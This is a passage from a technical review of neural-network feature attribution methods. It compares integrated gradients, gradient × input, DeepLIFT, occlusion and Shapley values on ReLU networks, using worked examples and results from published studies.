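Most users approximate IG by taking gradients at m evenly spaced points and averaging them. The usual version is a left sum, which includes the baseline but not the input. For the running example with m = 10, the unit is on at six of the ten points, so the scores are (1.2, 0.6) instead of (1.33, 0.67). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 gradients and suggest adding more until the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) within about 5%.

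Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to test this advice on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For every test image, they used a black baseline and compared exact IG with the approximation obtained by following the advice. They also counted how many samples an approximation needed to get within 5% of the exact scores and stay there as up to five more were added.

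| Network | Mean error of the usual approximation | Gradients for exact IG | Samples for 5%, left sum | Samples for 5%, right sum | Samples for 5%, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The usual approximation was therefore off by a quarter to almost a half, even though its scores had roughly the right sum. The sum is a weak check because errors in different features can cancel. For |x1| − |x2|, a single gradient at the baseline gives scores of (−3, 3), which sum to zero, as they should, but both have the wrong sign. Swain and Singhi (2024) point out in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that, in general, the error in the sum is only a lower bound on the total error of the scores.

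A few hundred samples were usually enough for 5% accuracy, although the paths crossed thousands of regions. An approximation can evidently skip most regions with little error, presumably because neighbouring slopes are often similar or their differences cancel out. However, the sample counts are somewhat too low because Sotoudeh and Thakur left out images that needed more than 1,000 samples.

The trapezoidal rule, which averages the left and right sums, needed 20–40% fewer samples per image on average. Along the path, a feature's slope is constant between jumps, and the errors occur at the jumps. Suppose the slope jumps by d between two samples that are 1/m apart. The left sum uses the old slope for the whole gap, so its error can be as large as d/m and is always in the same direction. The trapezoidal rule uses the average of the old and new slopes, so its error is at most d/(2m) and can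 be in either direction. In the running example with m = 10, the right sum gives (1.4, 0.7) and the trapezoidal rule gives (1.3, 0.65), which is closer to the exact scores than either the left or the right sum.

The trapezoidal rule isn't always better. If the jump comes just before the next sample, the left sum is almost exact and the trapezoidal rule is off by nearly d/(2m). For every network they tested, Sotoudeh and Thakur found images on which the trapezoidal rule was less accurate than the left and right sums. They still recommend it, and suggest running ExactLine on a test set beforehand to find how many samples a given network needs.

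Textbook error bounds do not carry over directly to ReLU networks. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives the standard bound for a right sum with m steps, which shrinks in proportion to 1/m but assumes a limit on how fast the slopes can change. ReLU networks break this assumption because their slopes jump. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/m, because the errors from all the steps add up to at most the total size of the jumps divided by m. But more refined rules bring no general gain. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that sampling at the midpoints can make the error fall with 1/m² if the model and path are smooth enough, a condition that the jumps in slope violate.

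Placing the samples well can help when there are few of them. Swain and Singhi use 200 images to estimate how fast the gradients change along the path, then choose sample points that minimise an error bound and reuse them for every image. On InceptionV3, an image classifier, the gradients changed fastest at about α = 0.1, where the image becomes bright enough for the network to respond to it. With 16 samples, their method reduced the relative error in the sum from 0.708 to 0.404. With 128 samples, it made almost no difference (0.066 against 0.065). With 64 evenly spaced samples, the error on this network was about 17%, well above the recommended 5%.

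The number of steps needed varies a lot between models. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026), the error in the sum was typically below 1% with only 8 steps for a small ReLU network trained on MNIST digits. For a vision transformer, which isn't piecewise linear, the average scores for one class of images were off by 1.8% at 128 steps and 0.2% at 512. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports that IG stabilized after about 500 steps on the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral but needed more on Qwen, for which the study used 1,000. These figures measure only the error in the sum, so the errors in individual scores may be larger.

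Another approach is to design the network so that IG is easy to compute. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, did this for graph neural networks, whose inputs are sets of linked items such as the atoms of a molecule. They replaced ReLU with z + θz², where θ is a learned number. This makes the output a polynomial in the inputs, so a suitable weighted sum of a few gradients gives the exact integral. Their network with four such blocks needed eight gradients. Its accuracy was less than one percentage point below an ordinary network's on four of five datasets, and higher on the fifth. Their method doesn't apply to ReLU networks, but some ReLU networks need only a single gradient.

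### When one gradient is enough

If the whole path lies in one region, the average slope is a_P, and IG equals a_P ⊙ (x − x′). With a zero baseline, this is gradient × input. Regions are convex, so the path stays in one region whenever the baseline and the input have the same activation pattern. Changing the bias of the running example from −1 to 1 gives a unit that is on at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its output rises from 1 to 4 along the path, and both methods give the scores (2, 1).

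With thousands of units, the two patterns will hardly ever match. A more useful condition comes from Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. They prove that IG with a zero baseline equals gradient × input for any nonnegatively homogeneous network, meaning one for which

f(αx) = α f(x) for every α ≥ 0.

The proof takes only a few lines. Differentiate both sides with respect to x_i. By the chain rule, the left side gives α times the partial derivative at αx, and the right side gives α times the partial derivative at x. For α > 0, dividing by α leaves

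∂f/∂x_i (αx) = ∂f/∂x_i (x).

The slopes are therefore the same at every point on the path from zero to x, except perhaps at zero itself, and a single point does not affect the average. The average slopes along the path equal the slopes at x, so IG_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i (x).

A ReLU network without biases is nonnegatively homogeneous. If the input doubles, every pre-activation z in the first layer doubles. Because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), every activation doubles too, and so on up to the output. The same argument works for any factor α ≥ 0.

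The theorem also has a geometric explanation. Multiplying the input by a positive number never changes the sign of any z, so it never switches a unit on or off. Every region is therefore a cone with its tip at zero, like the wedge x2 > x1 > 0 in the small network with two hidden layers. A ray from zero that starts in one of these cones never leaves it. For the input (1, 2), the slopes are (−1, 0) along the whole path from zero, and both methods give (−1, 0).

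Biases move the boundaries away from the origin. In the running example, the bias of −1 puts the boundary at 2x1 + x2 = 1, and the ray from the origin towards (1, 1) crosses it a third of the way along. Without the bias, the boundary would be 2x1 + x2 = 0, which passes through the origin, so the unit would be on along the entire ray. Both methods would then give (2, 1), which sums to the new output of 3.

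Hesse and colleagues also cover functions that scale with a power of α, so that f(αx) = α^k f(x) for some degree k ≥ 1. The slopes at αx are then α^(k−1) times the slopes at x. The average of α^(k−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so

IG_i = (1/k) · x_i · ∂f/∂x_i (x).

Piecewise-linear networks can only have k = 1, but networks that square or multiply their features can have higher degrees. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x1^100 · x2 at the input (2, 2) with a zero baseline, where the output is 2^101 and the degree is 101. Gradient × input gives x1 a score of 100 times the output and x2 a score equal to the output. Dividing both by the degree gives the IG scores, which are 100/101 of the output for x1 and 1/101 for x2.

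Either condition is sufficient, but neither is necessary. The slopes could change along the path and still average to the slopes at x, though that would be a coincidence.

### Networks without biases

Hesse and colleagues show that removing the biases is enough to make many standard networks homogeneous, because leaky ReLU, max-pooling, average pooling, convolutions and skip connections all scale with their input in the same way as ReLU. They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases, and measured the average relative difference between gradient × input and a numerical approximation of IG on the validation images. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the correct category is among the network's five best guesses.

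| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference between the methods with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Hesse and colleagues attribute the small remaining differences to numerical approximation. In networks with biases, gradient × input can fail badly as a substitute for IG. Some of the 79–98% gap may be sampling error in IG, but Hesse and colleagues report that their approximation converged after about 128 steps, and the gap is much larger than even the errors Sotoudeh and Thakur found.

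Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues were surprised that the drop was so small, since earlier work had described biases as important for performance. They suggest that the networks may learn to compensate by averaging within layers, but they did not test this. The theorem does not apply to a network that already has biases. Using it requires training a new network without them, and the scores then explain the new network.

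Hesse and colleagues tested the attribution scores by blurring more and more of each image, in an order set by the scores. In one test they blurred the parts ranked least important first, so good attributions should keep the output for the correct class high. On the bias-free AlexNet, gradient × input and IG both scored 7.38, but IG took 128 gradients per image instead of one. The plain gradient scored 3.87, only slightly better than random attributions at 3.81.

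The reduction in computation matters most when developers use attributions during training. An attribution prior is a penalty that steers the network towards attributions with a desired property, for example by discouraging reliance on a feature it should ignore. The training program must compute attributions at every step, and an earlier study that used IG this way reported a thirty-fold increase in training time. Hesse and colleagues tried a prior that favours concentrating the scores on few features, using networks that predicted ten-year survival from 118 medical attributes. To imitate a shortage of data, they drew 200 training sets of 100 people each.

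The bias-free network predicted better than networks trained with the other attribution methods that use one gradient per example. The main competing method, expected gradients, averages IG over randomly sampled baselines. It needed about 32 samples to match the bias-free network and did slightly better with more. Hesse and colleagues attribute this advantage to the fixed baseline and missing biases of their method. They estimate that training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet using expected gradients with 32 samples would take about 130 times as long as with their method, or several months instead of several days.

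Homogeneity also restricts what a network can learn. Scaling the input by a positive factor scales all the class scores equally, so it never changes which class scores highest. This can be an advantage for photographs. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of the test images, the ordinary AlexNet became much less accurate, but the bias-free one did not. In other settings the overall size of the input matters, and a bias-free network could not learn, for example, to raise an alarm only when every sensor reading has doubled. Its output for an all-zero input is also always zero for every class, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may be a problem for some tasks. They recommend checking the effect on accuracy before removing the biases from a model.

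The result also depends on the zero baseline. Features close to zero tend to get low scores, which can be misleading if such values are meaningful. With another baseline, such as an average image, the path no longer runs along a ray from zero, so it can cross regions even in a bias-free network, and computing IG again takes many gradients.

Shifting the data also breaks the property. In the coordinates u = x − 1, the bias-free unit ReLU(2x1 + x2) becomes ReLU(2u1 + u2 + 3), which has a bias, and gradient × input no longer matches IG with the shifted baseline.

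## DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley values

IG averages slopes along the path from the baseline to the input, which can take hundreds of gradients. DeepLIFT estimates a similar average from one forward pass at the baseline, one at the input and one backward pass. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents it as a way to explain how the output differs from the output at a baseline. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each activation function with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input, both relative to the baseline.

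In the running example, z rises from −1 to 2 and the unit's output rises from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 2/3. Multiplying it by the weights and by the changes in the features gives (4/3, 2/3), the same scores as IG.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to fix two faults of gradients. The first is saturation, where the gradient is zero because the output has levelled off. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), but gradient × input at (1, 1) gives both features a score of 0. DeepLIFT replaces the ReLU's gradient with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input between the two points. The input goes from 1 to −1 and the output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2 and each feature scores 0.5. The second fault is that scores can jump suddenly. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes 10, while the DeepLIFT score starts at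 0 and grows with the output.

### One chain rule for several methods

The chain rule computes a partial derivative by following every route through the network from a feature to the output. It multiplies the weights and the activation slopes along each route, then adds up the routes. Ancona and colleagues show that three methods use this same procedure and differ only in the slope they put in at each activation. Write σ for the activation function and z̄ for the value of z at the baseline:

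| Method | Slope at each activation | Result multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | σ′(z) | x_i |
| ε-LRP, ε → 0 | σ(z) / z | x_i |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | (σ(z) − σ(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x_i − x′_i |

IG multiplies the true slopes along each route through the network and then averages the products over the path from the baseline to the input, while DeepLIFT averages the slopes at each activation before multiplying them.

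If a ReLU network has no biases and the baseline is zero, every z̄ is zero. The DeepLIFT ratio is then σ(z)/z, so DeepLIFT equals ε-LRP, which equals gradient × input. IG also gives the same scores, by the theorem of Hesse and colleagues. For ReLU(2x1 − x2) at (1, 1), all four methods give (2, −1).

### Where DeepLIFT and IG agree

DeepLIFT Rescale equals IG exactly for any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, with or without biases. Such a network has the form

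f(x) = c + Σ_j v_j σ(z_j), where z_j = w_j·x + b_j.

On the straight path from the baseline, each z_j moves at constant speed from z̄_j to its final value. The average slope of its activation is therefore

∫₀¹ σ′(z̄_j + α(z_j − z̄_j)) dα = (σ(z_j) − σ(z̄_j)) / (z_j − z̄_j),

which is the DeepLIFT ratio. Nothing else in the gradient changes along the path, so both methods give feature i the score

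(x_i − x′_i) · Σ_j v_j w_ji · (σ(z_j) − σ(z̄_j)) / (z_j − z̄_j).

If z_j equals z̄_j, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary slope, and so does IG, because z_j stays constant along the integration path. For the network h from the previous section, with two hidden units, both methods give (4/3, 5/3).

A second layer breaks the equality. Take

q(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 0.5) + x2 − 1)

at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, where the output is 0.5. The inner unit's z goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and its output from 0 to 0.5, a ratio of 1/2. The outer unit's z goes from −1 to 0.5 and its output from 0 to 0.5, a ratio of 1/3. DeepLIFT multiplies the two ratios for x1 and uses only the outer one for x2, which gives (1/6, 1/3). On the IG path, the outer unit is on only for the last quarter. The inner unit is on throughout that quarter, so the slopes there are (1, 1) and the IG scores are (1/4, 1/4).

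DeepLIFT makes two errors here. It treats the inner and outer units as if they switched on independently, although the inner unit is always on when the outer one is, so x1 gets too little attribution. It also treats the outer z as if it moved at constant speed, but z speeds up once the inner unit switches on. As a result, z is above zero for only a quarter of the path, although positive values make up a third of its range, so x2 gets too much attribution.

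DeepLIFT has a worse problem with networks that multiply units together. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2). At (2, 1) the output is 1, but their formulation of DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 1, because it leaves the slope of the multiplication unchanged. The scores sum to 2 instead of 1, so completeness fails. IG gives (0.75, 0.25). LSTM networks, which process text one word at a time, multiply units in their gates. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT gave no meaningful results on them.

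### The wiring matters to DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also violates implementation invariance. Consider again the two networks that compute the same function:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

Sundararajan and colleagues explain that the chain rule does not hold for ratios of finite changes. The inequality they print to show this is an equality when every quantity is a single number, because the middle difference cancels. The chain rule fails only when several features or units feed into a later activation, as they do here. Sundararajan and colleagues also list LRP among the methods that violate the axiom, but LRP's ε rule with biases in its denominators equals gradient × input on ReLU networks, so it gives (3, −1) for both versions.

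DeepLIFT's developers accept the criticism. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) advise that DeepLIFT may not always be preferable because of it. They also compared DeepLIFT with IG on the hidden units of an MNIST network. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of units that differed most from their baseline values, reset them to those values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the units' scores. In the second layer, the mean error was 255.1 for DeepLIFT Rescale and 255.5 for IG with ten steps, but DeepLIFT took 14 seconds and IG took 564. The test is weak evidence about which is more accurate, because multiplying the gradient by the difference from the baseline did equally well, with an error of 255.3.

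### Removing features

Occlusion removes one feature at a time by setting it to its baseline value. The feature's score is the output at x minus the output with that feature removed. In the running example, the scores are (2, 1).

These are also the scores of gradient × input, because removing either feature alone keeps the input within its linear region or moves it only to the boundary. Ancona and colleagues point out that, in general, occlusion multiplies a feature's value by the output's average slope as that feature alone changes. It can therefore miss the combined effect of several features. In the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), removing either feature from (1, 1) does not change the output, so occlusion gives (0, 0).

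Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among the players in a team. The baseline Shapley value starts with all features at their baseline values, switches them to their input values one by one, and records how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. With n features, the formula in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) is

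φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where S runs over the sets of features without i, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values.

The two features in the running example can go in only two orders. If x1 goes first, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then to 2, so each feature gets 1. If x2 goes first, the output stays at 0 and then jumps to 2, so x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 0. The averages are (1.5, 0.5).

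Baseline Shapley values share many properties with IG, including completeness, linearity in the model and insensitivity to unused features. The two methods differ on a couple of axioms, including proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values if the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. IG satisfies this axiom. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 0.5), it gives (1/3, 1/6), whereas the Shapley values are (1/4, 1/4), because neither feature alone raises the output above zero.

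Demand monotonicity requires that if a function never decreases as a feature increases, raising that feature must not lower its score. Shapley values satisfy this, but IG does not. For example, for min(x1, x2) with a zero baseline, IG at (1, 0.5) assigns the whole output of 0.5 to x2. If x2 rises to 3, the output grows to 1, but IG now assigns all of it to x1, so the score of x2 falls to 0. The Shapley value of x2 rises from 0.25 to 0.5. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) proves that each method is the only one that satisfies a suitable set of axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers for the minimum somewhat subjective.

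Their practical objections are stronger. A 100 × 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, so switching them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than IG needs. The partly switched images may also be unlike any in the training data.

DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, that borrows from Shapley values. At each activation, it sorts the incoming changes into a positive and a negative group and gives each group its average effect over the two possible orders. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced it because the Rescale rule, like IG, credits only the smaller input of a minimum. The methods so far give the following scores, all with a zero baseline:

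| Method | Running network at (1, 1), output 2 | q at (1, 1), output 0.5 | min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, ε-LRP (ε → 0), feature scores of full-gradients | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| IG | (4/3, 2/3) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1, 0) |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | (4/3, 2/3) | (1/6, 1/3) | (1, 0) |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | (4/3, 2/3) | (1/6, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Occlusion | (2, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
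| Baseline Shapley values | (3/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/2) |

For the minimum, the DeepLIFT rows assume that the network computes x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2).

### No scores fit every removal

Ideally, the scores of any group of features would add up to the drop in output when those features are removed. Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-n when it holds for every group of n features. When n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness. Occlusion satisfies it for n = 1 by construction.

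They state in Proposition 4 that the methods they study satisfy the property for every n if and only if the model behaves linearly. In the running example, removing x1 lowers the output by 2 and removing x2 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by only 2, so no pair of scores can match all three drops.

The proposition is slightly too strong because its proof assumes that any nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal changes the output by a different amount than the sum of their separate removals. ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) is a counterexample. It is nonlinear, but with a zero baseline all the methods in the proposition give (ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2)), and the attributions of any set of features sum to the change in output when that set is removed. Attributions can match every removal in this way only if the features' effects add up, a condition that a trained network will rarely meet.

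Since the property almost always fails, Ancona and colleagues measured how badly. For each group size, from one feature to about 80% of them, they drew 100 random groups from an input. They correlated the summed scores of each group with the change in output when they set its features to zero, and averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset. The models were:

- a fully connected and a convolutional network for MNIST digits, each with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus activations
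- a convolutional network for CIFAR10 photographs
- InceptionV3 for ImageNet photographs
- a shallow network and an LSTM that judge whether film reviews are positive.

Occlusion correlated best for very small groups, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. IG and DeepLIFT had very similar correlations everywhere except on the LSTM, so the differences that a second layer can cause seem small in practice. On the shallow review network, all methods agreed and their correlations were close to the maximum for almost every group size, so each word's contribution apparently depended little on its context. On InceptionV3, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a contribution wrong.

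Ancona and colleagues found that group size mattered when they deleted pixels, in order of their scores, from the input to an MNIST network with sigmoid units. Deleting pixels by the occlusion ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the IG ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle of the digit mattered much, but many of them together did.

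The correlations don't change if every score is too large by the same factor. In the running example, the gradient × input scores are exactly 1.5 times the IG scores, so both would correlate equally well with any set of removals. What "removal" means also depends on the data. The MNIST pixels ran from −1 for the background to 1 for a stroke, so setting a pixel to zero turned it grey rather than black.

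### Dividing up joint effects

The conflict between removals comes from effects that features produce only together. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe each method by how it divides these joint effects. Their example is a network that recognises a study room from objects that are either present (1) or absent (0):

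3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

With all three objects present, the output is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects have a joint effect of 2. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, so the book scores 3⅔ and the others ⅔ each. Removing any one object eliminates the joint effect, so occlusion assigns all of it to each object, and the book scores 5 and the others 2 each.

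For a general model, Deng and colleagues use a Taylor expansion around the baseline, which writes the function as a sum of products of powers of the features' changes. A term that contains a single feature belongs to that feature's independent effect, and a term with several features belongs to their joint effect. They prove that the total joint effect of a set S equals its Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory:

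J(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

where T runs over all subsets of S, including S itself.

In the running example, x1 alone raises the output by 1, x2 alone by 0, and both together by 2, so the joint effect is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. Occlusion adds this full 1 to each feature's attribution, giving (2, 1). Shapley values split it equally, giving (1.5, 0.5). IG assigns 1/3 of it to x1 and 2/3 to x2, giving (4/3, 2/3).

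For polynomials, IG divides each term in proportion to the powers. It splits x1²·x2·x3² in the ratio 2 : 1 : 2, whereas Shapley values would give each feature a third. ReLU networks have no such powers. The running network is flat at (0, 0), so every term of its Taylor expansion there is zero, even though the output at (1, 1) is 2. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not apply to ReLU, and suggest softplus networks as a guide. But the expansion doesn't help much with a sharp softplus either. With s_t from the previous section, the series for the running example converges at (1, 1) only if t is below about 1.1, where the function is still much smoother than ReLU.

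The results for occlusion and Shapley values still hold, because the Harsanyi dividend is computed from the network's outputs alone. Because IG is linear in the model, it still assigns each feature its independent effect. How it splits the joint effect depends on the slopes along the path, not on any powers.

DeepLIFT and IG also differ, even though the framework gives them identical formulas. The DeepLIFT theorem covers the step from one layer to the next, while the IG theorem covers the whole network, and the scores for q show that combining these steps does not give IG. Gradient × input also fits the framework awkwardly. An earlier version, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), expands around the input, where gradient × input is the first-order term for a zero baseline. The 2023 version expands around the baseline,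 where the slopes are usually different.

Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should cover nearly all of the expansion, assign each effect only to the features involved in it, and distribute each effect exactly once. IG, Shapley values and both DeepLIFT rules satisfy all three criteria. Gradient × input and ε-LRP fail because they use only first-order terms, the α-β rule fails because it can assign effects to uninvolved features, and occlusion fails because it counts joint effects repeatedly. In numerical checks on polynomials and small sigmoid networks, with baselines close to the input, the predicted scores were within 3% of the actual ones.

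### Credit from other regions

A method that removes features has to evaluate the model at other points, and those points may lie in regions where the model works quite differently. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that this makes Shapley values unreliable as local explanations. They study local Shapley values, which replace an absent feature with random values from the data instead of one baseline value. Their example has six independent features:

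f(X) = a1·X1 + a2·X2 if X6 ≤ 0

f(X) = a3·X3 + a4·X4 if X6 > 0

For an input with x6 ≤ 0, the model ignores X3. Nevertheless, the local Shapley value of X3 is

½ · P(X6 > 0) · a3 · (x3 − E[X3]).

The factor is ½ because X6 comes after X3 in half of all orders. In those orders, X6 is still random when X3 enters, so the model may be using X3. If a3 is 1, all features are uniform between −1 and 1, and x3 is 0.8, the score is ½ · ½ · 0.8 = 0.2.

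Their Theorem 2.1 gives a general formula for piecewise-linear models with independent features and box-shaped regions, whose sides are parallel to the axes. For a feature that plays no part in defining the boxes, the formula simplifies to

φ_i = (x_i − E[X_i]) · Σ_k p_k a_{k,i}.

Here a_{k,i} is the feature's slope in box k, and p_k is the probability of landing in box k when the features that come after i in a random order take random values. Like IG, this averages regional slopes, but with different weights. A feature can therefore get a nonzero score even if its slope is zero in the input's own box. Amoukou and Brunel say such a feature may even be "globally irrelevant", by which they mean only that no boundary depends on it. A feature that the model never uses has zero slope in every box and still scores zero.

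The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, because their regions, unlike those of decision trees, are generally not box-shaped. In the running example, the boundary 2x1 + x2 = 1 is slanted. The same thing still happens in ReLU networks, though. If the input and baseline in the running example are swapped, so that the input is (0, 0) and the baseline is (1, 1), both slopes at the input are zero, but the baseline Shapley values are (−1.5, −0.5).

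Amoukou and Brunel propose an alternative, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates). It measures how much worse the prediction for each data point becomes without each feature, then groups points with similar results and gives each point its group's average. If a group lies entirely within one region, its scores do not depend on the coefficients of other regions. Otherwise, the error grows with the share of points from other regions.

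They tested R-LOCO on the six-feature model with all coefficients equal to 1. They left out X6 and checked whether the two highest-scoring features were the two in use. R-LOCO was right 97% of the time and local Shapley values 41%. When x6 ≤ 0, the exact Shapley values are 0.75 times the feature's value for X1 and X2, and 0.25 times for X3 and X4. Ranking by these scores would pick the right features about 80% of the time, so the surprisingly low 41% must be partly due to how they computed or ranked the values.

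R-LOCO scores measure lost accuracy, so they do not add up to the model's output. R-LOCO also gives every input in a group the same explanation, and it can fail to separate regions. For example, if a model outputs X2 when X1 ≥ 0 and −X2 otherwise, leaving out either feature causes the same squared error on both sides of X1 = 0. Amoukou and Brunel show that also comparing the signed errors solves this case.

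One defence of Shapley values is that they measure something different. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that a Shapley value depends on what the user means by an absent feature. An absent feature may take one baseline value, random values from the data, or random values consistent with the features already known. In the six-feature example, someone who knows only that x3 is 0.8 should expect an output of 0.4, since X6 is positive half the time. Someone who already knows that X6 is negative learns nothing from x3. The score of 0.2 is the average of 0.4 and 0, so it correctly describes how much we learn from x3 when we may not know X6.

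It is the wrong number for a user who wants to know how the model uses X3 at this input, because the model does not use X3 there. But strictly forbidding credit from other regions would also rule out the scores of (0.5, 0.5) for the saturated network, where both slopes at the input are zero even though the features raised the output from 0 to 1.

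## Do the axioms force gradient × input?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the choice between attribution methods matters less than it seems, because any method that satisfies the usual axioms gives scores close to those of gradient × input. If so, the other methods would share its faults, including one they mention, its tendency to act as an edge detector on images.

The argument has four premises: completeness relative to a fixed baseline, insensitivity to unused features, linearity in the model and continuity in the model. The first three imply an exact formula with an unknown remainder, and the fourth limits the size of that remainder.

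### From the axioms to the slopes

If a function depends on only one feature, insensitivity gives every other feature a score of zero, so completeness gives that one feature the whole change in output. For x1² at x1 = 3 with a baseline of 1, x1 must score 9 − 1 = 8. An affine model is a sum of one-feature functions and a constant, and the constant adds nothing to any score. By linearity, each feature's score must therefore be its slope times its change from the baseline.

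For a smooth model f, Taimeskhanov and Garreau pick a point x0 and split f into its tangent there and a remainder R:

f(z) = f(x0) + ∇f(x0)·(z − x0) + R(z)

The tangent is affine, so its scores are known. Writing A(f) for the attribution of f at x, linearity gives

A(f) = ∇f(x0) ⊙ (x − x′) + A(R).

The first term is gradient × input when x0 = x and the baseline is zero. The formula is exact, so methods that satisfy the three axioms can differ only in how they attribute R.

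This is where continuity comes in. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a strong version, Lipschitz continuity. If the outputs of two models never differ by more than δ, the distance between their attributions must be at most Lδ, where L is a constant for the given method and input. They also assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1. Let d be the number of features and M the largest curvature of f in this box (formally, the largest operator norm of its matrix of second derivatives). No two points in the box are more than √d apart, so R is never larger than dM/2. Since the zero function scores zero, the length of A(R) is at most

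L·d·M/2.

This is their Theorem 2.1, and it gives a useful bound for nearly linear models. For x1 + x2 + 0.1·x1·x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, gradient × input gives (1.1, 1.1), while IG and baseline Shapley values give (1.05, 1.05). M is 0.1, and L is 2 for baseline Shapley values with two features, so the bound is 0.2, compared with an actual distance of about 0.07.

However, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the gradient at the input, because x0 can be any point in the box. When M is small, the slopes are almost the same everywhere, so the choice of point hardly matters.

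The theorem applies to the usual methods on ReLU networks only if those methods are continuous in the model and the bound still holds for functions with kinks. The calculations below, which check both conditions, are new and unpublished.

### IG is not continuous in the model

Take a sawtooth function of x1 − x2, with height 1/n and slopes of n and −n, that passes through zero on a rising edge. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x1 − x2 is always zero, so the whole path lies on that edge. The gradient there is (n, −n), so the IG scores are n and −n. As n grows, the function approaches zero everywhere but its scores grow without limit, so no single constant L works for every n.

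A single tooth is enough, and it needs only two ReLU units:

ReLU(10(x1 − x2) + 0.1) − ReLU(10(x1 − x2) − 0.1) − 0.1

The tooth's output stays between −0.1 and 0.1, yet IG at (1, 1) gives (10, −10). Adding the tooth to the running example changes the output by at most 0.1 anywhere and not at all at (1, 1), but the IG scores go from (1.33, 0.67) to (11.33, −9.33). Sarpong and Commey note that adversaries can produce arbitrary attribution maps with negligible changes to the prediction, and the tooth is a very simple way to do this. Restricting the models to smooth functions would not help, because sin(n²(x1 − x2))/n also gets the scores (n, −n).

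Theorem 2.1 therefore does not cover IG when there are two or more features. With one feature, IG equals the change in output, which is continuous in the model.

For smooth models, a direct argument still shows that IG is close to gradient × (input − baseline). The slopes at two points differ by at most M times the distance between the points. Averaging this difference over the path bounds the gap by M√d/2 in the unit box, without using L. For x1 + x2 + 0.1·x1·x2, the gap equals this bound, 0.07.

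The theorem covers baseline Shapley values, because they depend only on the model's outputs at finitely many points. Each Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs. If no output changes by more than δ, each difference changes by at most 2δ, and so does their average. L is therefore at most 2√d. But the resulting bound, d^1.5·M, is weak when there are many features. For an image with 10,000 pixels, it is a million times M.

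### The bound breaks down at kinks

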